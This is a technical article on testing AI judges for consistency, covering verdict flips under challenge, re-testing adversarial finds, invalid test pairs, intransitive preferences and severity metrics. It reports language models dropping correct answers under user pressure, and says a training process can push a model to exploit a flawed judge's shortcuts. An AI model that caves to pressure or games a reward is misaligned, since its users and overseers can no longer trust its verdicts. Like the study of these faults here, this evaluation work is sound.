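If an item has one right label, a flip proves that at least one of the verdicts is wrong. But the wrong verdict may be the first one, in which case the argument improved the judgment. A judge that never changed its verdict would pass the test but be useless for hearing appeals. Some items may also have no single right label. Whether a political answer "hedges" depends on how strictly one defines the term, and Zhao and colleagues had no reference labels for those tasks.

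A cleaner check keeps the argument the same and varies only how the judge receives it. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then showed each model a different answer with another model's reasoning. In one version, this came as a user's follow-up message. In the other, the model saw both answers side by side and chose between them. A consistent judge should choose the same answer in both versions.

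Seven of the eight models adopted the other answer more often when it came as a follow-up than when the two answers were presented side by side. The averages over all eight were 56.1% and 43.6%. The merits of the argument can't explain this 12.5-point difference. But the models also often chose the other answer in the side-by-side comparison, so many of the changes in conversation may have been responses to the argument itself. The models are old now, and Zhao and colleagues did not run this comparison on the models they tested.

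Two judges with similar flip rates can also behave very differently. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, compared each challenged conversation with a copy that omitted the challenge. When the user stated an opposing opinion on arithmetic problems, the challenge made Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandon wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 points. Sonnet usually redid the calculation, and most of the replies that showed working reached the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without showing any working, and abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points.

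Sonnet 4.6 had one of the highest flip rates among the judges in the Meta study, but its record on arithmetic suggests that this rate may not show how readily it gives up correct verdicts.

### Flips toward and away from the right answer

Five of the six datasets have reference labels, so Zhao and colleagues could check whether each flip moved toward or away from the correct label. Under scripted challenges, 56% to 63% of flips moved away from it, compared with 70% under adaptive pressure. For example, if half of 100 two-label verdicts flip and 70% of those flips move away from the correct label, 35 right verdicts become wrong and 15 wrong ones become right. Accuracy then falls by 20 percentage points.

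This doesn't mean that judges give up right verdicts more readily than wrong ones. If a is the share of first verdicts that are right, c the share of right verdicts that flip and w the share of wrong verdicts that flip, the share of two-label flips that move away from the truth is

a·c / (a·c + (1 − a)·w).

A judge that starts out mostly right has more right verdicts to lose. In Kim and Khashabi's follow-up test, about half of the first answers were right by design. The models changed 45.2% of their right answers and 66.4% of their wrong ones, so about 40% of the changes were for the worse. At the same two rates, if 75% of the first answers had been right, 67% of the changes would have been for the worse. Zhao and colleagues do not report how accurate their judges were at the start, so a reader can't tell from their figures whether the judges changed wrong verdicts more readily than right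 ones.

The formula also matters for interpreting the rise to 70% under adaptive pressure. If every verdict flipped, the share moving away from the truth would equal the judge's initial accuracy. A challenger that flips more verdicts pushes the share toward that accuracy, even if its arguments are no more misleading.

Zhao and colleagues also tested 60 combinations of dataset, scale and type of challenge separately. Significantly more than half of the flips moved toward the correct label in only three of them. They conclude that challenging the judge lowered its accuracy in the other 57, but a result that isn't significantly positive may be too close to an even split to show whether accuracy rose or fell.

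Models seem much more likely to give in when they can't work out the answer. Yang and colleagues found that, on the hardest puzzles, models not using reasoning gave in 3.5% of the time on puzzles they could reliably solve and 35.5% of the time on puzzles they couldn't. This fits the Meta results, in which the most flips generally came from telling AI-written text from human text, a task with little evidence to check.

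### Predicting which verdicts will flip

If flips are concentrated on items that judges can't settle, signs of doubt that take little compute to measure should help predict the flips. Zhao and colleagues compared three such signs: the size of the majority among the nine judges before any challenge, how often a judge repeats its verdict at temperature zero, and whether the verdict stays the same when the arguments are reordered.

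| Predictor | Average correlation with flips, all challenges | Adaptive challenge only |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the nine judges | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Agreement across repeated runs | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Same verdict in both orders | 0.37 | 0.38 |

Agreement among judges was the best predictor of flips for every type of challenge, but its rank correlation with flips varied from 0.86 on one combination of task and challenge to 0.01 on another. These are absolute values, since more agreement goes with fewer flips. Measuring agreement also requires access to several models, whereas the other two predictors work with a single judge.

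Repetition may do worse partly because it separates so few items. On the two-label hedging task, repeated runs changed the verdict only 0.1% of the time, so almost every item had the same score.

A tester could use these signals to choose items for the expensive adaptive test, but challenging only the doubtful items would miss many flips. Huang and Zhang asked models each moral question 21 times before challenging them. Stating an opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger when a model's 21 answers had been clearly split than when they had been unanimous. Yet for the three models that this challenge moved most, the unanimous questions still produced about half of the total effect, because there were so many more of them.

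## Telling real violations from artefacts of the search

An adversarial search keeps the test cases where a judge's verdicts look most contradictory. These apparent contradictions can be real inconsistencies, but they can also come from random noise, test pairs wrongly treated as equivalent, or rules that correct verdicts need not obey. Random samples contain these artefacts too, but a search concentrates them, so its findings need stricter confirmation.

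### The largest gap from a consistent judge

Suppose a judge has no real inconsistencies, but each score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A tester scores 1,000 essays and a paraphrase of each, then subtracts one score from the other. The differences average zero and have a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71. If the noise is normally distributed, the largest of 1,000 draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The largest difference therefore averages about 2.3 points, which looks like a serious contradiction on a ten-point scale.

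Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a general formula for this effect. They studied models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version with the best score, but the same mathematics applies to a search for large gaps. Let s be the standard deviation of the true gaps, e the standard deviation of the noise in a measured gap, and κ the expected largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. On average, the largest of K measured gaps overstates its own true value by

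κ × e² / √(s² + e²).

For K = 1,000, κ is 3.24. If s is 0.5 and e is 0.71, the largest measured gap averages 2.8 points, of which 0.9 is real.

Noise also varies between inputs, and a search tends to select the noisiest. In Ayyagari's repeated runs, the flips were concentrated on close calls, so a search that rewards changed verdicts would converge on those comparisons. The judge's overall results may still look stable. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that rerunning an unchanged judge on Arena-Hard moved the total score by about a point but changed 21.2% of the individual outcomes.

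### Measuring the finds again

To correct for this, the tester can query the found pairs again and report only the new measurements. The search selected the pairs partly because noise inflated their gaps, but the noise in a new call is independent of that selection. In the first example, the 2.3-point gap would average zero on re-testing. Averaging the old scores with the new ones would bring back part of the bias. The tester also has to switch off any cache that returns saved replies, since those aren't new measurements.

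*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) shows how much re-testing can change a result. The study used an optimising search and a random search, with equal budgets, to look for reward settings that help an AI agent learn. The optimiser's three finalists scored 0.68 to 0.71 during the search, while the random search's finalists scored 0.51 to 0.61. On fresh random seeds, the optimiser's finalists all fell, by 0.10 to 0.18, and the others all rose, which put the random search slightly ahead. Metoyer tentatively attributes this to selection on noisy scores. That can't be the full explanation, because the random search's finalists were also the best of many noisy scores and should have fallen too.

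Re-testing removes the bias but leaves ordinary measurement error. In Hu and Tang's main experiment, the final scores on 16 reused test items were 13 to 20 points too high. Using 64 fresh items removed the average bias in the measured gains, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

The number of repeats should therefore depend on how many pairs the tester has to check. Suppose a search on the consistent judge returns 50 pairs and the tolerance is 0.5 points. With ten fresh calls per text, the gap between a pair's two new average scores has a standard error of 0.22, so each pair has a 1.3% chance of exceeding the tolerance by luck. That gives an average of 0.6 false confirmations among the 50 pairs. Twenty calls per text reduce this to 0.04.

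Re-tests also need a control. *JudgeSense* (2026) shows the judge each item four times, twice with each of two wordings of the instructions. Agreement between identical wordings measures the noise. The drop in agreement when the wording changes estimates the effect of rewording, though it can understate the effect for a noisy judge, which has less agreement to lose. A tester can also run the whole search with a transformation that changes nothing. Any gap this search finds is noise, so the largest gaps show how much chance alone can produce with the same search budget.

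### Pairs that are not equivalent

Re-testing does not remove invalid pairs, such as those where a paraphrase changes the meaning, because the same change is present in every run. It can even make them a larger share of the remaining violations. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) gives a fuller account of the 561,000 tests that Cho and colleagues summarised. Only 62% of the 967 violations inspected by hand were real. The most common fault was a bad change to the input, such as a "misspelling" that turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile.

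The researchers then reran failed tests nine more times. Of the violations caused by bad input changes, 46% recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real ones. Suppose a tester has 80 real violations and 20 caused by bad input changes, and keeps only those that recur every time. About 17 real violations and 9 false ones remain, so the false share rises from 20% to 35%.

A "worse" version of an input can be invalid too. Deleting an essay's best paragraph should lower its score, unless the deletion also brings an overlong essay within the word limit. SANE's validity formula includes a separate condition for this.

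Search drifts toward invalid pairs because they reliably produce large gaps. Suppose 2% of paraphrases change the meaning, and 80% of those produce a large gap, compared with 1% of faithful paraphrases. Then 62% of the large gaps come from paraphrases that change the meaning. If the search builds its next paraphrases from the ones that produced large gaps, most will also have an altered meaning.

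Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, studied four programs that search for word substitutions that make a classifier fail. All four tended to choose replacements with low similarity to the original word. Crowd workers rated whether single substitutions preserved the meaning, and only 24% passed for TextFooler, the best of the four programs. An altered text is valid only if every substitution in it is valid, so at that rate 6% of texts with two substitutions would be valid, and 1.4% of texts with three. Hauser and colleagues estimated that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks were invalid.

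That standard may be stricter than a given judge requires. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) reports that up to 93% of TextFooler's altered texts kept their original sentiment, compared with only 58% of the volunteers' rewrites that fooled the classifier. A film review can lose some details and remain negative, so such changes need not invalidate a test of a sentiment judge. For a judge of overall quality, though, almost any change in meaning could justify a new score.

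### Sound checks and wide coverage

One defence is to restrict the search to edits that rarely produce invalid pairs, such as rotating a chess position without pawns. Changing only the criminal record in a bail case leaves little doubt about which version is worse, and Fluri and colleagues still found contradictions in 78 of 1,560 cases with such edits. But restricted edits can't expose weaknesses that appear only in freely written text. Fluri and colleagues expect that as models improve and violations become rarer, testers may have to accept less certain checks and have people or trusted models review the apparent violations.

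Similarity limits have the same trade-off. When Hauser and colleagues required each replacement word to have a similarity of at least 0.5 to the original, one attack's success rate on news articles fell from 65% to 16%, and another's fell from 79% to 21%. Much stricter limits would also have excluded substitutions that the crowd workers accepted. Sentence-level similarity was a poor guide on its own, as the program with the strictest sentence limit had the lowest share of acceptable substitutions, at 3%.

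When the search can make less restricted changes, a validator, usually another model, can screen them. In Go, a stronger program did this. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) describes a test for judges of document-based answers, in which a model rewrites a fact in the source documents. Validation gates check, among other things, that the rewrite is well formed and that it would change a faithful answer. The gates rejected 3 of 12 changes to a location but none of 46 changes to a cause. The rejected cases stay in the published record so that readers can see what was removed.

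Validators make mistakes, and a search can learn to exploit them. In the paraphrase example above, a validator that rejects 90% of the unfaithful paraphrases and accepts 95% of the faithful ones cuts the invalid share of large gaps from 62% to 15%. The validator wrongly accepted the remaining invalid pairs, and a search that builds on them will produce more like them.

People should therefore audit the finds themselves. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an audit in which one reviewer read 100 edited texts that a validator model had accepted. The original label was still correct for 94 of them, and in the other six the edit had subtly changed the meaning. But the audit sampled from all accepted texts, and the error rate could be much higher among those with the largest gaps.

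### Typing errors that look like bias

In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested judges that look for social bias. Each item describes two people and asks a question that invites a stereotype, such as which of two employees on a double shift "lacked the stamina". The judge reads a chatbot's response and decides whether it points to one person, the other or neither. Ryu and colleagues count the first two verdicts as biased and the third as neutral. They then added typing errors to about 30% of the words in 3,822 responses and ran the judges again.

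| Judge | Neutral verdicts that became biased | Biased verdicts that became neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

For Llama, the typing errors raised the share of biased verdicts from 44.7% to about 51%. GPT-5.4's changes were close to balanced, and some may be ordinary variation between runs.

Random variation in the judge can't explain the results for the three open models, which ran with sampling switched off. The particular typing errors don't explain them either. Ryu and colleagues generated a mixture of typing errors, informal spelling and missing punctuation with four random seeds. With each seed, Llama changed between 253 and 288 verdicts from neutral to biased, and at most four from biased to neutral.

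It is less certain that every pair is valid. The rules change only the surface of the text, but nobody checked that readers would still understand it the same way. The rules also garbled names, and Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that a judge might match a misspelt name to the closest option. Still, if the errors had mainly destroyed information, more verdicts should have become neutral. Llama's imbalance was also proportionally greater with mild errors (240 to 2) than when every eligible word contained an error (403 to 8).

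Most of Llama's changes are therefore probably real violations of the rule that spelling should not affect the verdict, but they are not evidence that the misspelt responses are biased. Someone using Llama to search for biased text would tend to collect badly typed text, and could mistake the judge's weakness for a property of the writers.

### Whether preferences must be transitive

Even when a pair is valid and the result is repeatable, the verdicts may contain no error, because correct verdicts may not have to obey the rule being checked. Transitivity is the most disputed case. If a judge compares cities by population, a cycle must contain an error, because populations have a single order. Essays or jokes may have no single order of quality, so a cycle in verdicts about which is better may not contain an error.

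The main argument that rational preferences are transitive is the money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives the example of an academic choosing between a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The academic prefers A to B and B to C for the prestige, but C to A for the money. Starting with A, they pay a dean $20 each time to swap A for C, C for B and B for A. They end up with their original contract and $60 less.

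An academic who saw this coming could refuse the second swap, so Gustafsson gives a version that works even with foresight. The dean first offers to let the academic keep A for a small fee. If they refuse, the dean offers B in exchange for A, and if they refuse that, C in exchange for A. The academic can reason backwards:

1. At the last offer, they would take C, which they prefer to A.
2. At the second offer, the choice is therefore really between B and C, so they would take B.
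3. At the first offer, the choice is therefore between A with a fee and B. They prefer A even with the fee, so they pay for something they could have kept for free.

Gustafsson assumes that knowingly paying in this way is irrational, and that rational preferences can't force someone to do so in any possible situation, however unlikely. Most theorists agree that violating transitivity is irrational, but Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) name several who disagree. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, notes that critics dispute both that cyclic preferences allow exploitation and that exploitation proves irrationality. The classic argument also covers only cycles of strict preference, so it does not show that a judge whose ties are intransitive is irrational.

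One reply is that sensible ways of weighing several criteria can produce cycles. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes a rule that can be applied to essays. Suppose a judge cares most about originality but can't measure it precisely. The judge picks the more original of two essays if they differ by more than one point in originality, and otherwise picks the clearer one.

| Essay | Originality | Clarity |
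|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 6 |
| Y | 3 | 4 |
| Z | 4 | 2 |

X beats Y and Y beats Z on clarity, but Z beats X on originality.

Tversky also showed that people could behave this way. He designed gambles to exploit such a rule, screened 18 students for signs of using it, and tested the eight who qualified. Each compared every pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks. Six showed intransitive preferences, and for five the result was statistically significant. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober later re-examined the data in *Transitivity of Preferences* and argued that unambiguous evidence of intransitivity was still lacking.

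Tversky doubted that the behaviour was necessarily irrational. A shortcut can save effort and work well when nothing is designed to exploit it, as his experiments were. The same defence could be made for a judge whose cycles appear only under adversarial search. It is weak if the judge supplies a training reward, because training then pushes the model to exploit the shortcut.

Another defence of cyclic preferences is that an option's value can depend on the alternatives. In a case that Gustafsson discusses, someone prefers staying home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home, because staying home would be cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering. Gustafsson answers that "staying home" and "staying home as a coward" are different outcomes, so the three preferences form no cycle. Whether this defence works for an AI judge depends on the task. An essay's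 quality does not change when it is compared with a different essay, but the best addition to an anthology depends on what else is available.

Cycles can also arise when a judge combines several standards that are each consistent. If three voters rank A, B and C as ABC, BCA and CAB, a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether something similar happens inside language models. They ran seven open models repeatedly on two factual and two subjective tasks, varying the prompt wording, order and labels. In nearly all cases, the choices were too intransitive to come from a single ranking with random noise, and a mixture of rankings often predicted them better.

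Even if this explanation is right, a cycle in judgments of isotope half-lives, one of the factual tasks, is still an error. A cycle in judgments of jokes may mean that the judge switches between defensible tastes. Repeating the comparisons can't show whether a cycle is an error or the result of mixed standards, because mixed standards will keep producing the same cycle. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) treats most cycles in AI judges' preferences as noise to filter out, but concedes that judgments on several criteria can be legitimately intransitive.

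### Checks that are safe for questions of taste

| Check | Does it bind on questions of taste? |
|---|---|
| Same input again | Yes, if the judge can declare a tie |
| Swapped order | Yes, if the judge can declare a tie |
| Reworded instructions with the same meaning | Yes, if the judge can declare a tie |
| One added flaw, with everything else equal | Yes, if the change is clearly a flaw |
| Overall scores against comparisons | Only if the instructions fix how to weigh the criteria |
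| Transitivity of overall preference | Not in general |

Ties matter because a judge forced to choose between equally good jokes may reasonably pick either. Yagubyan found that judges often chose a winner even when their own average scores showed little difference. The added-flaw check borrows "souring", Gustafsson's term in the money-pump literature for making an option worse in one respect and leaving the rest unchanged. The check works under any weighting of the criteria that gives the flawed respect some weight.

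A cycle of preferences can still be a practical problem, even in matters of taste. As Tversky points out, if one candidate is chosen through a series of pairwise comparisons, the winner depends on the order of the comparisons. A tester can report this order dependence as a fault in a ranking system without claiming that any single verdict is wrong.

### Confirming a find

The procedure below puts the cheap steps before those that need people.

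1. **Before the search, fix the rules.** Write down the check, why it binds for this judge, the tolerance, the permitted moves and the rule for grouping similar finds.
2. **Group the finds.** Choose one pair from each group to represent it.
3. **Re-test the representatives.** Use fresh calls, set their number in advance, mix repeats of both versions, and discard the scores from the search. If a representative fails and another pair from the group takes its place, count that as an extra test when working out the expected number of false confirmations.
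4. **Check validity.** Screen the survivors with a validator, then have people read them without seeing the judge's verdicts. Mix in pairs that showed no gap, so that the reviewers can't assume every pair is a suspected failure.
5. **Check that the rule binds on this pair.** A recipe that is sound in general can fail on a particular text.
6. **Apply the same change to new inputs.** This shows whether the find is an isolated failure or part of a wider weakness. An isolated failure is still a violation.
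7. **Report the losses.** State how many groups entered and survived each step, and give gap sizes only from the re-test.

A simple starting rule for grouping is to count two pairs as one finding if they use the same recipe and come from the same base input or template, or if one descends from the other in the search. If the search made many small changes, the tester can also undo them one at a time. When undoing the same change removes the contradiction from two pairs, they probably share a cause.

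In Ryu and colleagues' data, the number of findings depends on whether a tester counts items or questions. The 3,822 items come from 42 questions, each repeated with 91 pairs of names. With the combined noise, 288 of Llama's verdicts changed from neutral to biased, but repeats of the same question are not separate findings. The number of biased verdicts increased on 41 of the 42 questions and did not change on the other. All 41 increases came from the same recipe, so a tester should report one weakness, confirmed on 41 questions.

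## Scoring how severe a violation is

To compare judges or decide which fault to fix first, a tester needs to measure how severe violations are as well as count them. A search can raise the count by making small changes to one failing input. A thousand essays whose scores each shift by a tenth of a point may also matter less than one applicant whose acceptance becomes a rejection.

### Gaps, flips and thresholds

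The simplest measure is the gap between the verdicts, such as the difference between an essay's score and its paraphrase's score. Another is whether the decision flips, which depends on the cut-off. If the cut-off is 6, a change from 5.9 to 6.1 flips the decision, but a change from 7 to 9 doesn't, even though it is ten times larger.

For a set of test pairs, the tester can report the share of gaps above a threshold, but a single threshold can hide large differences. Fluri and colleagues tested the chess engine Leela by rotating or mirroring the board and, separately, by playing the engine's own recommended move. Each check moved the evaluation by more than 0.05 in roughly 20% of positions. Changes above 0.5 were about three times as common for rotating or mirroring (0.09%) as for the recommended move (0.03%). A plain rate of violations does not measure size at all. For example, the conflict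 ratio that Wang and colleagues use counts a pair of answers scored 5 and 1 the same as a pair scored 4 and 3 if the judge's direct comparison favors the lower-scored answer.

Gaps can also mislead when verdicts are probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 0.5 chance of happening and a 0.6 chance of not happening, and another gives 0.89 and 0.01. Each pair should add up to 1, and both miss by 0.1. But the first forecaster's answers imply a 0.5 or a 0.4 chance that the event happens, which is a modest disagreement. The second's imply a 0.11 or a 0.01 chance that it doesn't happen, and someone insuring against that outcome would pay eleven times as much under the first figure as under the second.

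### Betting against the verdicts

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure a violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. They treat each forecast as a price in a betting market and assume that each bet moves the price, because at fixed prices the trader could bet without limit and make unlimited profit from any inconsistency. A trader who moves the price of an event from p₀ to p earns ln p − ln p₀ if the event happens, and ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − p₀) if it doesn't.

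Let a be the forecaster's probability that the event happens, and b its probability that the event does not happen. The trader moves these prices to p and 1 − p, which add up to 1. The total profit from the two markets is

- 2 ln p − ln[a(1 − b)] if the event happens, and
- 2 ln(1 − p) − ln[(1 − a)b] if it doesn't.

Raising p increases the first amount and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is highest when the two are equal. This happens when

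p/(1 − p) = √[a(1 − b) / ((1 − a)b)].

Substituting this value of p into either line gives the **arbitrage metric** for the negation check:

V = −2 ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)].

For the forecasts 0.5 and 0.6, the square roots are 0.447 and 0.548, and V is about 0.010. The trader sets the prices at 0.45 and 0.55 and earns V whatever happens. For 0.89 and 0.01, the square roots are 0.939 and 0.033, and V is about 0.057. The second violation is 5.6 times as severe as the first, although the gap is the same.

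The logarithmic score measures a forecaster's accuracy by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to what actually happened. V is the amount by which the trader's prices are certain to beat the forecaster's on this score. The guarantee covers the two forecasts together, not each one separately. When Paleka and colleagues used such corrected prices as forecasts, accuracy did not reliably improve.

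V grows roughly with the square of the gap between forecasts, so forecasts of 0.5 and 0.51 get a V of about 0.0001, a hundredth of the value for 0.5 and 0.6. Paleka and colleagues count a violation only if V is at least 0.01.

The same definition works for other checks, so their scores share a unit and a tester can add them up. One such check is that the probability of P multiplied by the probability of Q given P should equal the probability of both. A forecaster that gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 for these has made two estimates of the joint probability, 0.25 and 0.4, and V is 0.026. Paleka and colleagues tested ten checks and calculated most of the scores numerically, because the formulas become unwieldy.

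Their results for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, show that more frequent violations can be less severe on average. On questions from forecasting websites, the model broke the rule that P and Q must have the same total probability as "P or Q" and "P and Q" in 65% of cases, with an average V of 0.09. It broke the limits on the probability of "P or Q" in only 48% of cases, but the average V was higher, at 0.11.

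### Applying the metric to comparisons

The negation formula that Paleka and colleagues used for forecasters also fits a judge that states the probability that answer A is better than answer B. Let a be the probability that A is better when A comes first, and b the probability that B is better when B comes first. If order has no effect, a and b add up to 1. A judge that favours whichever answer comes first might give a = 0.7 and b = 0.6, for which V is 0.095.

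If the judge can also declare a tie, the same derivation gives

V = −2 ln Σ √(q₁(k) · q₂(k)),

where k runs over the three outcomes (A wins, B wins, tie) and q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities the judge gives them in the two orders. Wang and colleagues already extract such probabilities in both orders, and add them together to reach a single verdict. A tester could use the same numbers to measure how badly the two orders disagree.

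The metric can't measure how severe a violation is when the judge returns only labels, because treating each label as a probability of 0 or 1 makes V zero when the two orders agree and infinite when they don't. The tester can instead estimate probabilities from repeated runs, but ten identical verdicts still give an estimate of exactly 1. Adding half a vote to each side lowers this to 0.95 and keeps V finite. The betting interpretation also assumes that one answer really is better, so it is weaker for questions of taste.

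### Measuring the gap in standard deviations

Paleka and colleagues' second measure, the **frequentist metric**, compares a violation with the errors of an honest but imprecise forecaster. This imaginary forecaster simulates the world n times and reports how often each event happens. Its forecasts vary by chance, with a variance of p(1 − p)/n, so they vary more near 0.5 than near 0 or 1. For the negation check, the metric is

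v = |a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001).

The 0.001 prevents division by zero. With n = 400, a violation is v/0.05 standard deviations from what consistent forecasts would give on average. The forecasts 0.5 and 0.6 have a v of 0.14, or 2.9 standard deviations, while 0.89 and 0.01 have a v of 0.30, or 6.1. Paleka and colleagues set the limit at 2.58 standard deviations, which the imaginary forecaster would exceed about 1% of the time. The tester still has to measure the real forecaster's noise by repeating calls, because n sets how strict the test is and doesn't estimate that noise.

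For small violations of this check, V is close to v²/2, so the two metrics rank them almost identically. Their averages differ more, because squaring lets a few extreme violations dominate the average arbitrage score.

### How well the metrics track accuracy

Paleka and colleagues compared both metrics with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A lower score is better. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 that a language model generated from news articles. The table shows the correlation across forecasters between the severity of their violations and their Brier scores.

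| Check | Arbitrage, websites | Frequentist, websites | Arbitrage, news | Frequentist, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Negation | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| Limits on "P or Q" | 0.14 | 0.24 | −0.24 | −0.31 |

Forecasters with more severe inconsistencies generally made worse forecasts, but this relationship depended more on the choice of check than on the choice of metric. On the news questions, forecasters that violated the negation check more severely were, if anything, slightly more accurate.

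Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which accounts for part of the correlation. For comparison, Paleka and colleagues correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on a test of college-level knowledge, and found 0.55 for the website questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The frequentist metric's correlation was clearly higher, but the arbitrage metric's was only slightly higher. The analysis included at most 14 forecasters, and several used the same underlying model. Even with 14 independent forecasters, a correlation of 0.62 would have a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.9.

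These correlations concern whole forecasters, so they do not show that a pair of forecasts with a higher V contains a larger error than another pair from the same forecaster. V gives only a minimum for a pair's error.

### Counting the damage from a cycle

Preference cycles need different measures, because each comparison in a cycle may look reasonable by itself. Kendall and Babington Smith proposed the best-known measure in 1940, according to *The number of circular triads in a pairwise comparison matrix*. It counts **circular triads**, which are cycles of three items.

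A tester can get the count from the number of wins. In any triple without a cycle, exactly one item beats the other two. An item with w wins is therefore the top item in w(w − 1)/2 triples, and the number of circular triads among n items is

d = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ wᵢ(wᵢ − 1)/2.

Suppose a judge compares five essays and its verdicts fit the ranking A, B, C, D, E, except that it prefers E to A. The essays have 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins, respectively. In seven of the ten triples (3 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0), one essay beats the other two, so the remaining three triples are circular. Each consists of A, E and one of B, C or D.

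Kendall and Babington Smith turned the count into a coefficient by dividing it by the largest possible count and subtracting the result from 1 (Kułakowski, 2017, *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties*). For an odd number of items n, the maximum is (n³ − n)/24, which is 5 for five items. The coefficient in this example is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4, where 1 means no cycles. The judge scores worse than one that tossed a coin for every verdict, which would average 2.5 circular triads, even though only one of its ten verdicts was odd.

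Four items can form at most two circular triads when the judge must pick a winner, but Kułakowski shows that all four triples can be inconsistent if ties are allowed. For example, this happens when A beats B, C beats D and every other comparison is a tie. A coefficient that ignores ties is therefore unsuitable for judges that declare many of them.

Another measure is the smallest number of verdicts the tester must reverse to restore a ranking. In the example it is one, because reversing the verdict on A and E removes all three cycles. The two measures can differ on which set is worse. If six essays form a top three and a bottom three, with a cycle inside each group, there are only two circular triads, but the tester must reverse two verdicts. Feng and colleagues' total-order violation is a version of this measure that covers both orders and ties.

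Finding the smallest number of reversals is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large set. Lampis (2021), in *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP*, studied the same problem in elections, where majority preferences can also be cyclic. The difficulty rarely matters for tests of AI judges because most use small sets. A computer can check all 40,320 possible rankings of eight summaries, for example. A simple count of reversals, however, gives a narrow preference the same weight as an overwhelming one. Lampis describes a related voting rule, Kemeny's, that weights each comparison by the margin of victory. A tester could do the same with the judge's stated probabilities, so that reversing a 51% verdict would count much less than reversing a 99% one.

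### The size of a money pump

The amount that someone with cyclic preferences would lose to a money pump also measures how serious the cycle is. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) applies this idea to shoppers. Suppose a household buys basket x for $10 when basket y costs $9. Later, after prices change, it buys y for $10 when x costs $8. Each time it could have bought the other basket for less, so its choices contradict each other. A trader who bought x for $8 and y for $9 and sold each to the household for $10 would make $3. The money-pump index divides this $3 by the household's total spending of $20, which gives 15%.

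Echenique and colleagues studied two years of supermarket purchases by 494 households. Of these, 396 (80%) made contradictory choices at some point, but the index was typically about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 a month. Errors in the recorded prices could explain violations of that size, although the test for this tends to miss real irrationality. The index suggests that the inconsistencies cost households little, even though the count alone would make most of them look irrational.

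Even measures based on money can disagree. An older index, devised by the economist Sydney Afriat, measures how much wasted spending one has to tolerate before the contradiction disappears. It depends only on the weakest link in a cycle, whereas the money-pump index adds up all the links. Echenique and colleagues constructed a cycle of three purchases that is negligible by Afriat's index but has a money-pump index close to 100%. Their money-pump index is hard to compute for long records. With 26 observations per household, there are about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles. In a comment on *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues showed that finding a household's average or median index is computationally hard.

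Some AI judges can output the margin by which they prefer one answer to another. If a judge prefers A to B by 2 points, B to C by 1 and C to A by 3, the margins around the cycle add up to 6. A cycle with three margins of 0.1 adds up to only 0.3, although each cycle counts as one circular triad and can be removed by reversing one preference.

### Separating the ranking from the cycles

HodgeRank, a method from Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, splits a whole set of margins into a part that fits a ranking and a part that runs in circles. Let Xᵢⱼ be the margin by which the judge prefers item i to item j, with a negative value if it prefers j. HodgeRank gives each item a score s, chosen to minimize

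Σ (Xᵢⱼ − (sᵢ − sⱼ))², summed over all the pairs compared.

If the judge has compared every pair once, an item's score is the sum of its margins divided by the number of items. The cyclic part is the part of the margins that the scores can't explain. The cyclicity ratio is the squared size of the cyclic part divided by the squared size of all the margins. It is 0 if the margins fit a ranking perfectly and 1 if they contain no ranking.

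Suppose that the judge's margins for the same five essays equal the number of places between them, so that A beats B by 1 and C by 2. But E beats A by 0.5, when A should beat E by 4. The squared margins add up to 34.25, of which the cyclic part accounts for 12.15, so the ratio is 35%. If the exception were instead that C beats A by 0.5, the ratio would be only 8%. In both cases the tester has to reverse one verdict, but E's win over A contradicts the other verdicts far more strongly than C's would.

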